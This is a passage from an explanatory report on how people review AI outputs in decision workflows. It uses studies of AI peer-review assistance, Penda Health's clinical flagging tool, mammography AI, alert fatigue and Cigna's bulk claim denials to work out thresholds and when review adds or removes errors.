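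These figures leave out any mistakes that all three readers shared, because Vivekanantha and colleagues counted every unanimous decision as correct. GPT-5 had selected the 251 papers from their titles and abstracts, so the test excluded any eligible papers that GPT-5 had rejected at that stage.

Other models have done worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reports that two locally run models found only 67.5% and 80% of the eligible records, so people had to settle the uncertain ones. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o accepted every study that ended up in the review, but in one batch it accepted only 58% of the records that people had accepted on title and abstract. The records it rejected and people accepted all failed the later full-text check, so sending these disagreements to an arbiter would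 have taken time without adding any studies to the review.

The largest use of a language model as an extra reader was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a system based on GPT-5 that wrote one labelled review for each of 22,977 papers, in addition to the human reviews. The system gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

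The human reviewers wrote their own reviews first. Under the AAAI instructions, they saw the AI review only after the conference rejected the paper or, if the paper went forward, while its authors were responding to the reviews. In the second case, they could still use the AI review as a second opinion and change their own reviews and ratings, so their final judgments might not be independent of it. The senior committee members and area chairs, who made recommendations on each paper, could see the AI review as soon as it was ready.

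In an optional survey, 13.8% of committee members who responded about an AI review said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Nearly half (46.6%) said it had found concerns that a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% said it had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught. These answers suggest that people and the model missed different things, but they are opinions from volunteers. In a separate test, the system found 64% of 783 errors that Biswas and colleagues had inserted into published papers. They did not give people the same test, so nobody can calculate the correlation between the errors that people miss and those that the model misses.

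Newer models write better reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 beat those of well-paid experts on every criterion they measured and contained incorrect claims about a third as often. They did not test whether editors make better decisions with both human and AI reviews.

AAAI-26 also had no rule for what counted as a disagreement. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) leaves differences to be handled in the authors' replies and the reviewers' discussion. When a model's review lists criticisms but gives no verdict, it can't be classed as agreeing or disagreeing with a recommendation to accept. In a benefits office, software could compare the model's answer with the caseworker's only if the model returned an amount and a list of deductions.

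### How arbiters treat the machine's answer

An arbiter who is biased for or against the AI can undo the benefit of two separate readings. Arbiters may defer to the AI too much, since the Greek teachers described earlier corrected harsh scores less when the scores were labelled as AI. In breast screening, though, the evidence suggests more that arbiters give the AI too little weight.

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of the Stockholm trial, in which a panel of radiologists discussed the flagged cases. The panel recalled 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist and 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer. The panel therefore found about five cancers per 1,000 flags from a single radiologist and ten per 1,000 from the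 AI. It seems to have required stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags. The researchers note that the reason may not be distrust, because the AI may flag signs that are harder for a person to see.

Warren and colleagues found that arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 34% of the cancers that were otherwise found only at the next screening round, about three years later. After arbitration, only 8.1% remained flagged, compared with 5.5% when both readers were human. Across all cases, arbiters overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls, but also 2,307 of its 3,124 wrong ones.

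Some of the 93 dismissals were reasonable given what the arbiters could see. Of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 and only the cancer in 24. Arbiters could often compare the images with earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. They also knew which opinion was the AI's, because its marks appeared on the images while the human reader's decision was on paper.

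Hiding the source of the first judgement made checking worse in the one randomised test among these studies. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women with a first reader's marks already on them. The first reader was either an image AI or another radiologist, and the experimenters disclosed which in a random half of cases. All the marks were plain boxes, so their appearance did not reveal the source. The radiologists corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not.

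One likely reason is that knowing the source helped the radiologists anticipate errors. Before the experiment, they had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and its common mistakes. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI, mainly because the radiologists rejected its false alarms. But the AI's errors may simply have been easier to recognise. Radiologists rejected 63% of its false alarms about large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 21% of those about benign masses.

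The experiment also differs from arbitration because each radiologist saw one earlier opinion instead of two conflicting ones. An arbiter who sees two conflicting answers already knows that at least one is wrong, so hiding their sources might do less harm.

As a compromise, a benefits office could show the arbiter both answers in random order and in the same format, with an amount, a list of deductions and the document behind each one. The format matters because free prose would probably reveal which answer came from the model. After the arbiter had recorded a decision, the software would reveal the source and let them reopen the claim if the model was known to make that kind of mistake. None of these studies tested this sequence, so the office would have to compare it with openly labelled answers on claims where it already knew the correct award.

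## The model only flags possible problems

In a flagging-only arrangement, the caseworker sees nothing from the model on most claims, whereas an independent second reader has to give an answer on every one. The caseworker reads the file, enters an award of $350 and moves to the next screen. In the background, software sends the file and the entry to the model, which looks for discrepancies and rates how serious each one is. If a rating is above a threshold the office has chosen, the caseworker sees a message, for example that the pay slip shows wages of $1,480 but the caseworker entered $1,840. The caseworker opens the pay slip, then corrects the entry or dismisses the flag.

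A model that only flags possible problems leaves the first judgment to the caseworker, who has no draft or recommendation to anchor on while working out the award. This protection is weaker if the flags also propose a solution, or if they arrive while the caseworker is still deciding other parts of the claim.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The fullest test of this arrangement with a language model comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's AI Consult tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes of clinical officers. Clinical officers have three years of training and a supervised internship, and they provide most primary care in Kenya. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the model returns a colour,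 a reason and a suggested action. Green shows only a tick. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave their decision unchanged.

Penda needed several attempts to decide when the check should run. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A benefits office would have the same problem if flags arrived after the caseworker had told the household the amount. Earlier checks also have a drawback, because after a red flag on the diagnosis, the clinician chooses the treatment with the model's advice already in mind.

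In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study's headline count is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. For clinicians without the tool, the model ran in "shadow mode", which logged its output but didn't show it to them. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

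The second figure amounts to one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%. Errors were still very common by the panel's standard, and two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one. The panel saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may have come from better recording rather than better care. Their visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 for clinicians without the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

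### How clinicians responded to red flags

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red flag unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the flags. Penda then made the system faster, appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, and coached clinicians individually. It also showed each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% afterwards.

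The support probably mattered, but Penda was repairing the software in the same weeks, so the figures can't separate the two effects. Using the left-in-red rate as a target also rewards clinicians for clearing a flag whether or not it was right, and they can sometimes clear one just by adding the words that the model checks for. An office that ranks caseworkers this way could teach them to clear flags without improving their work. It would do better to check a sample of dismissed flags and count only those that the caseworker should have acted on.

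AI Consult also interrupted clinicians more than "flagging-only" suggests. At the start, the model's first response to at least one section was red in 45% of visits. By the end, this had dropped to 35% for clinicians with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for those without. Korom and colleagues interpret the drop as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes, though the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the model wouldn't mark red.

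### What happened to patients

In the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients benefit from AI Consult. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

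The two groups' patients were unevenly distributed across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher). They had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

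A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, so much sound advice apparently went at least partly unused. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

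Even so, the panel gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded with the tool. Perhaps the better plans didn't lead to fewer treatment failures because about 98% of patients in both groups avoided failure anyway, so a mistake in the plan rarely showed up within two weeks. In a benefits office, by contrast, a wrong award harms the household directly, so fewer wrong awards would be a gain, provided the office checks awards against the correct amount rather than judging them by how complete the file looks.

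The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, but clinicians using an earlier version did adopt some harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from mid-2024, when clinicians still had to click a button to get the model's comments. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of these records, and 67 of the recommendations appeared in the final notes. This happened even though clinicians were far from accepting everything, leaving their notes unchanged in 62% of all the records. Adopting a harmful recommendation is a commission error, and a flag can cause the same error if it tells the caseworker what to do. A flag that only names the discrepancy and the two documents involved gives the caseworker less to copy.

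### Flags on peer reviews

In 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, tested a system that flagged possible problems in peer reviews for its 2025 meeting. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to receive comments from the system, which was built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system checked it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It sent its suggestions to the reviewer, who could ignore them.

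Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The revised reviews grew by about 80 words on average as reviewers added detail. Average scores changed by about the same amount in both groups. Papers whose reviewers were selected for feedback were accepted 32.3% of the time, against 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be chance. That fits the purpose of the system, which never saw the reviewers' scores and was instructed to improve the points already in a review, not to add new ones. These results are good evidence that a model can comment on someone's reasoning without moving their verdict much, but they don't show that flagging problems corrects wrong verdicts.

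The system commented on 84% of the selected reviews, and reviewers took up about 18% of its nearly 70,000 suggestions. The threshold for commenting varied with the kind of problem. The system often suggested adding detail but seldom pointed out a misunderstanding, because that required certainty and a quotation of the passage that proved it. A benefits office with the same settings would get many requests for fuller explanations and few warnings that a caseworker had misread a rule. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed ICLR reviewers, who welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper.

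### A safety net for mammograms

A flag can also point to a possible error in the verdict itself. In the German PRAIM study of breast screening, radiologists could use an image AI (not a language model) with a feature called the safety net. The radiologist read the mammogram first. If they found nothing suspicious but the AI rated the images highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted them to reconsider.

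*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 260,739 examinations where at least one radiologist used the software. The AI rated 3,959 of them suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 cases, because in most of the others they had already spotted something themselves. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis.

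Eisemann and colleagues say that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them. Overall, detection was 17.6% higher with the software, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.7. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and the researchers had to adjust for some preferring it for easy cases. It is also too early to tell how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were cancers. Still, the result shows that experienced staff will change their minds after a flag if flags are rare and the problem is serious.

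### The arithmetic of a threshold

How useful a flag is depends on both the model and how often the original decisions are wrong. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong decisions that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct decisions that it leaves alone. Suppose caseworkers make 1,000 decisions and get 3% wrong, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 24 of the 30 wrong decisions and 97 of the 970 correct ones. Only 24 of the 121 flags caseworkers get are right, and six wrong decisions go unflagged.

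Even with 90% specificity, four in five of the model's flags are false alarms, because correct decisions far outnumber wrong ones. Raising the threshold for flagging reduces false alarms but increases missed errors. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the model's underlying ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones stays about the same.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags | Flags that are right | Errors not flagged |
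|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 98% | 34 | 15 (44%) | 15 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 121 | 24 (20%) | 6 |
| Loose | 90% | 80% | 221 | 27 (12%) | 3 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 87 flags and finds nine more errors, or about one for every ten extra flags. Moving from the middle to the loose one adds 100 flags and finds only three more errors. At five minutes a flag, finding those three takes more than eight hours. An office might consider that time worthwhile for finding wrongly refused households but not small overpayments, and it can set a different threshold for each type of error.

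Flags also become less reliable as staff improve. If caseworkers learn from the flags and their error rate drops from 3% to 1%, the middle threshold will produce 107 flags, only eight of them correct. The office would then need a stricter threshold or a better model to keep the flags worth reading.

A threshold that worked on old cases may not suit new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, where live cases differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed resetting. A benefits office could check its threshold safely by running the model in shadow mode for a few weeks, as Penda did, and counting the flags it would have raised.

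### When people stop reading the flags

Too many false alarms lead to *alert fatigue*, in which people dismiss alerts without properly considering them. The best figures come from older hospital software that uses fixed rules, for example to warn about drug interactions. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, cites a study of two university hospitals where physicians overrode 2,280 of 2,455 drug alerts, or 93%. In another study it cites, the override rate for allergy alerts at two medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

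Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so high override rates don't prove that physicians were careless. But dismissing alerts can become a habit, and physicians may then dismiss the occasional important one too. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause of these dismissals in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted about 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

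The number of alerts mattered more than the number of patients. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of the clinician accepting any given one. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 14% when there are four and about 10% when there are five. Repetition also mattered, and about a quarter of the reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. But Ancker and colleagues found no steady decline in responses to six newly introduced reminders, which suggests that people tire of volume and repetition, not simply of an alert becoming familiar over time. The study was observational, so clinicians who got more reminders may have differed in other ways.

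Language models might cause less alert fatigue than fixed rules because they can take the rest of the file into account. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians acted at least partly on 77% of the red alerts reviewed, a far higher share than the New York clinicians did with drug warnings. But the alerts were for different problems, and some AI Consult users still complained of too many prompts or of warnings that exaggerated minor conditions.

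Fatigue can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive threshold. Suppose caseworkers correct 80% of the errors flagged at the middle threshold in the table, or 19 of 24. If the 221 flags at the loose threshold make them less attentive, and they correct only 60% of the errors flagged there, they fix 16 of 27, three fewer than at the middle threshold.

Dividing flags into tiers is one way to reduce the interruptions. Penda's first design had only red pop-ups. During testing, the team added yellow flags for moderate concerns, which clinicians could read when it suited them. The team adjusted the boundary between red and yellow by adding examples to the model's instructions. Missing vital signs stayed red, for instance, but the team relaxed the standard for missing details in a patient's history because it triggered too many pop-ups. There is little evidence for tiers on their own. Penda changed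 several things at once, and *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of measures against medication errors, found only single-site evidence that tiered alerts are feasible.

The New York results are also a reason to remove repeated flags. Once a caseworker in a benefits office dismisses a flag, the software could show it again only if the file changes. This remedy is plausible, but Ancker and colleagues suggested it without testing it.

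### When silence looks like approval

The other main risk of a model that only flags problems is omission errors, where people miss a problem because the model didn't flag it. Penda's clinicians at first waited after each entry in case an alert was coming. The team then added a green tick to show that the check had finished, but clinicians can also take the tick to mean that the entry is right.

The panel of physicians in the first Penda study rated visits of every colour, so we can check how reliable a green tick was. For each part of the work, the table gives the share of visits with an error in that part, grouped by the last colour the model assigned to it.

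| Part of the work | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

For diagnosis and treatment, a green tick meant a lower risk of error, but a third of the treatments with one still contained an error by the panel's standard. For the choice of tests, the colour gave no information about the risk. The figures show how many errors the model left unflagged, but nobody measured how many of those the clinician would have caught without the tick.

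PRAIM hints that reassurance reduces attention. Besides the safety net, its software tagged examinations as "normal" when the AI considered them clearly unsuspicious, and radiologists could see the tag before they started reading. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on examinations without a tag or an alert. Tagged mammograms are probably easier to read, so the tag may not explain the whole difference. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations, so they did not always treat the tag as final. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias, in this case to discourage unnecessary recalls.

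A missing flag can also mean that the check failed. At ICLR, 3,521 of the reviews selected for feedback got none. In 2,692 cases, the system rated the review as needing no improvement. In the other 829, the software withheld the suggestions because they failed automated quality tests. Reviewers who got no feedback could not tell which had happened. In the first weeks at Penda, red alerts did not display reliably. An infant with fever and low oxygen died after the model had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

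An office can make the absence of a flag less ambiguous by having the software list what it did not check. Instead of a tick, the screen might show that wages and rent match the documents, but that childcare costs were not checked because the file contains no invoice. Ordinary software should produce this list from its record of which documents the model received and which checks finished, since a model may describe its own work wrongly. None of these studies tested such a message. People could come to ignore it, so it should probably be short and mention only gaps that matter for the claim.

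Auditing unflagged cases has better support. The physicians' ratings of green visits were such an audit, and they exposed errors that no log of alerts would have shown. But the audit needs a large sample. At the middle threshold in the earlier example, 879 claims go unflagged and six of them, or about 0.7%, are wrong. An auditor who checks 100 of these at random will find no errors about half the time, and the office could wrongly conclude that there are none. If the office checks 50 a week for a year, it can expect to find about 18 errors, enough to see whether they share a cause. The auditors would also have to interview some of the households to find undisclosed income.

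## How workload and rare errors wear down review

Many of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two, and the advice was wrong in a quarter or half of the cases. In a benefits office, caseworkers review drafts all week, for years, and most of the drafts are correct. Their attention can fade, wrong drafts may become so rare that they stop expecting them, or the queue may grow longer than they have time to read.

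The psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948) ran the classic experiment on fading attention to find out why British radar operators missed signals during the Second World War. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours. It moved one step a second, and they had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times in each half hour. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in each of the later ones. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

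Reading claims is more varied than watching a dial, and skilled readers don't always show the decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) looked for it in a trial of about 1.2 million women in English breast screening. Two people read each batch of mammograms. For half of the batches, the second reader worked in reverse order, so the two readers would be most tired when looking at different women's images. Reversing the order did not change how many cancers they found, and detection did not fall as readers worked through a batch. So an office can't assume that the last file of the day gets the worst review. It would have to compare catch rates early and late in a shift to find out.

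Tiredness can also affect whether people consult a model. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision aid built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. For four weeks, physicians in one unit could open the tool while a parallel unit worked as usual, and the two units treated 1,138 patients. Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each additional hour on shift cut the odds of a physician opening it by 28%. At that rate, a physician who opened it for half of their patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

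Bad advice probably doesn't explain the decline, since expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. Yesil attributes it to fatigue, but later hours may also have brought different patients or bigger crowds, and some of the fall over four weeks may have been novelty wearing off. Physicians also remained selective, and their odds of using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

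The study measured how often physicians opened SHAKED, not how carefully they checked its advice. A tired physician who left it closed relied on their own judgment. In a draft-then-approve workflow, the draft is already on the screen and approving it takes the least work, so the same tiredness would probably lead to more approvals.

### Why people miss rare errors

Even alert people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping objects on a noisy background, much like a baggage X-ray. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

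Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

When targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report anything. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues attributed most of the extra misses to the demand for stronger evidence, because people also raised fewer false alarms. When errors in drafts are rare, a reviewer's wrong-override rate therefore tends to fall along with the catch rate.

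Both experiments used images. The effect very likely carries over to caseworkers reading letters, because they are also searching for something that is usually absent, but its size may differ.

Fewer errors can get through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them, because there are fewer to miss. In 1,000 of Wolfe's images, people would miss 35 tools if 500 were present, 16 if there were 100, and three if there were ten. But the reviewer becomes a weaker safeguard, and an office that measured the catch rate when the model was poor will overestimate how well its staff check a good one.

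### More drafts than the staff can read

Reviewing 1,000 drafts a week, such as income checks on food assistance claims, takes about 83 hours at five minutes each. That would fill the working week of two people, with no time for meetings, phone calls or holidays. If an office has two caseworkers who can each spend 25 hours a week on review, they can read 600 drafts properly. Either 400 more households join the backlog every week, or the caseworkers cut their time per draft to three minutes.

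Most managers will find quick reviews easier to accept than a backlog, because people complain about a backlog, but a quick review looks the same in the log as a careful one.

A language model makes this worse because writing time no longer limits the number of letters. When caseworkers wrote the letters themselves, an office could not produce more than its staff had time to think about. With a model, the number of drafts can double without anyone hiring more reviewers, which would leave the two caseworkers 90 seconds for each. Budgeting for exactly 83 hours isn't enough either, because the office can't carry over spare hours from a quiet week to a busy one.

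### Bulk denials at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, were rejecting claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a Cigna medical director, who signed the denial along with many others.

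According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 121,000. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Spending 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials takes 100 hours. If each took five minutes, the total would be 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

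Bulk signing also changed which claims were worth refusing. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as the tests, so Cigna had paid many of these bills. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its officials estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test. Medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

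Appeals were a poor way to find mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and overturned the decision.

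Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records. Even a rested and suspicious reviewer would have had almost nothing to check, so poor attention was not the main problem here.

Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It said PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, is used only after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It also said that the software matches codes without using algorithms or AI, that medical directors review the mismatches, and that physicians can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

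The 94% figure is a fair point about the system as a whole. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the software handled about five million claims in those two months and paid nearly all of them promptly. But the dispute is about how doctors reviewed the claims it did not pay. In its statement, Cigna doesn't say how long the doctors spent on each case or whether they opened a file.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm to deny health claims. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because medical directors used the software. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*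 (2025) reports that the ruling let part of the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Drozd also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that no such letters existed for these three, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A person who receives a refusal usually can't tell how it was reviewed without the organisation's own records.

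By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), lawyers for both sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

Regulators reacted within weeks of the original story. In May 2023, ProPublica reported that a committee of the US House of Representatives had asked Cigna for its legal memos on PxDx and its figures on appeals. Two bodies that accredit health insurers had opened investigations, and several state insurance commissioners wanted to examine the matter more closely.

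States have since passed broader laws on insurers' use of AI. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may make the final decision on medical necessity, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Arizona now requires a medical director to exercise independent medical judgment before an insurer denies a claim, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Can AI Replace Doctors* (2026). Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more laws.

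PxDx compares codes and writes no prose, so the Cigna case provides no evidence about how people read a language model's drafts. The case is still relevant to workflows that combine a large queue, a default that takes one click, and a scorecard that counts cases. A language model could make unread approvals harder to spot, because each household would get a fluent letter about its own circumstances.

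### When review adds more errors than it removes

The earlier formula for the error rate after review also shows when review is worth having. With a model error rate of *e*, a catch rate of *c* and a wrong-override rate of *o*, review helps only if it leaves fewer errors than the *e* that would go out without it:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o* < *e*

Subtracting *e*(1 − *c*) from both sides leaves *ec* on the right, so the condition becomes

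*ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*

The left side is the share of drafts that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer spoils.

Suppose the model gets 5% of 1,000 drafts wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the wrong drafts and spoils 1% of the correct ones. The reviewer corrects 25 of the 50 wrong drafts and spoils 9.5 of the 950 correct ones, so the number of errors falls from 50 to about 35. Now suppose a better model gets only 1% wrong, and the reviewer catches 30% of the wrong drafts and still spoils 1% of the correct ones. The reviewer corrects three of the ten wrong drafts and spoils 9.9 of the 990 correct ones. The office sends out about 17 wrong decisions, compared with ten if nobody had reviewed the drafts.

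The office still ends up with fewer errors overall with the better model, 17 instead of 35. But review now adds errors instead of removing them, and it takes 83 hours a week.

The catch rate a reviewer needs rises steeply as the model improves. These figures assume that the reviewer spoils 1% of correct drafts.

| Model's error rate | Wrong drafts in 1,000 | Correct drafts spoiled | Catch rate needed to break even |
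|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 9.2 | 11.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 9.5 | 19% |
| 2% | 20 | 9.8 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 99% |

The reviewer's catch rate is likely to fall as the model improves. A caseworker who reads 200 drafts a week gets 16 wrong ones if the model's error rate is 8%, and two if it is 1%. At a catch rate of 30%, the caseworker notices a mistake from the better model about once every eight working days. In between, every draft looks correct, which gives the caseworker more reason to trust the model. The remaining errors may also be subtler, since developers tend to fix the obvious kinds first.

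The second example assumes that the wrong-override rate stays at 1%. If reviewers respond to rarity as Wolfe's participants did, they will also change fewer correct drafts. At a wrong-override rate of 0.2%, the reviewer of the better model would spoil about two correct drafts and fix three wrong ones, so review would still help slightly. With a catch rate of 30%, review breaks even at a wrong-override rate of about 0.3%. But some wrong overrides will persist however good the model is, because they come from a reviewer's mistaken belief about a rule, as in the emissions experiment.

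An office can tell whether review reduces errors without knowing all three rates. It only needs to know whether reviewers turn more wrong decisions right than right decisions wrong. In the first example, 25 of the 34.5 changes of either kind are corrections, or 72%. In the second, only 23% are. To estimate this share, the office could have an expert re-examine a random sample of the drafts that reviewers changed, without telling the expert which version came from the model.

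### The argument for leaving the reviewer out

The formula shows only that review can do harm. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better.

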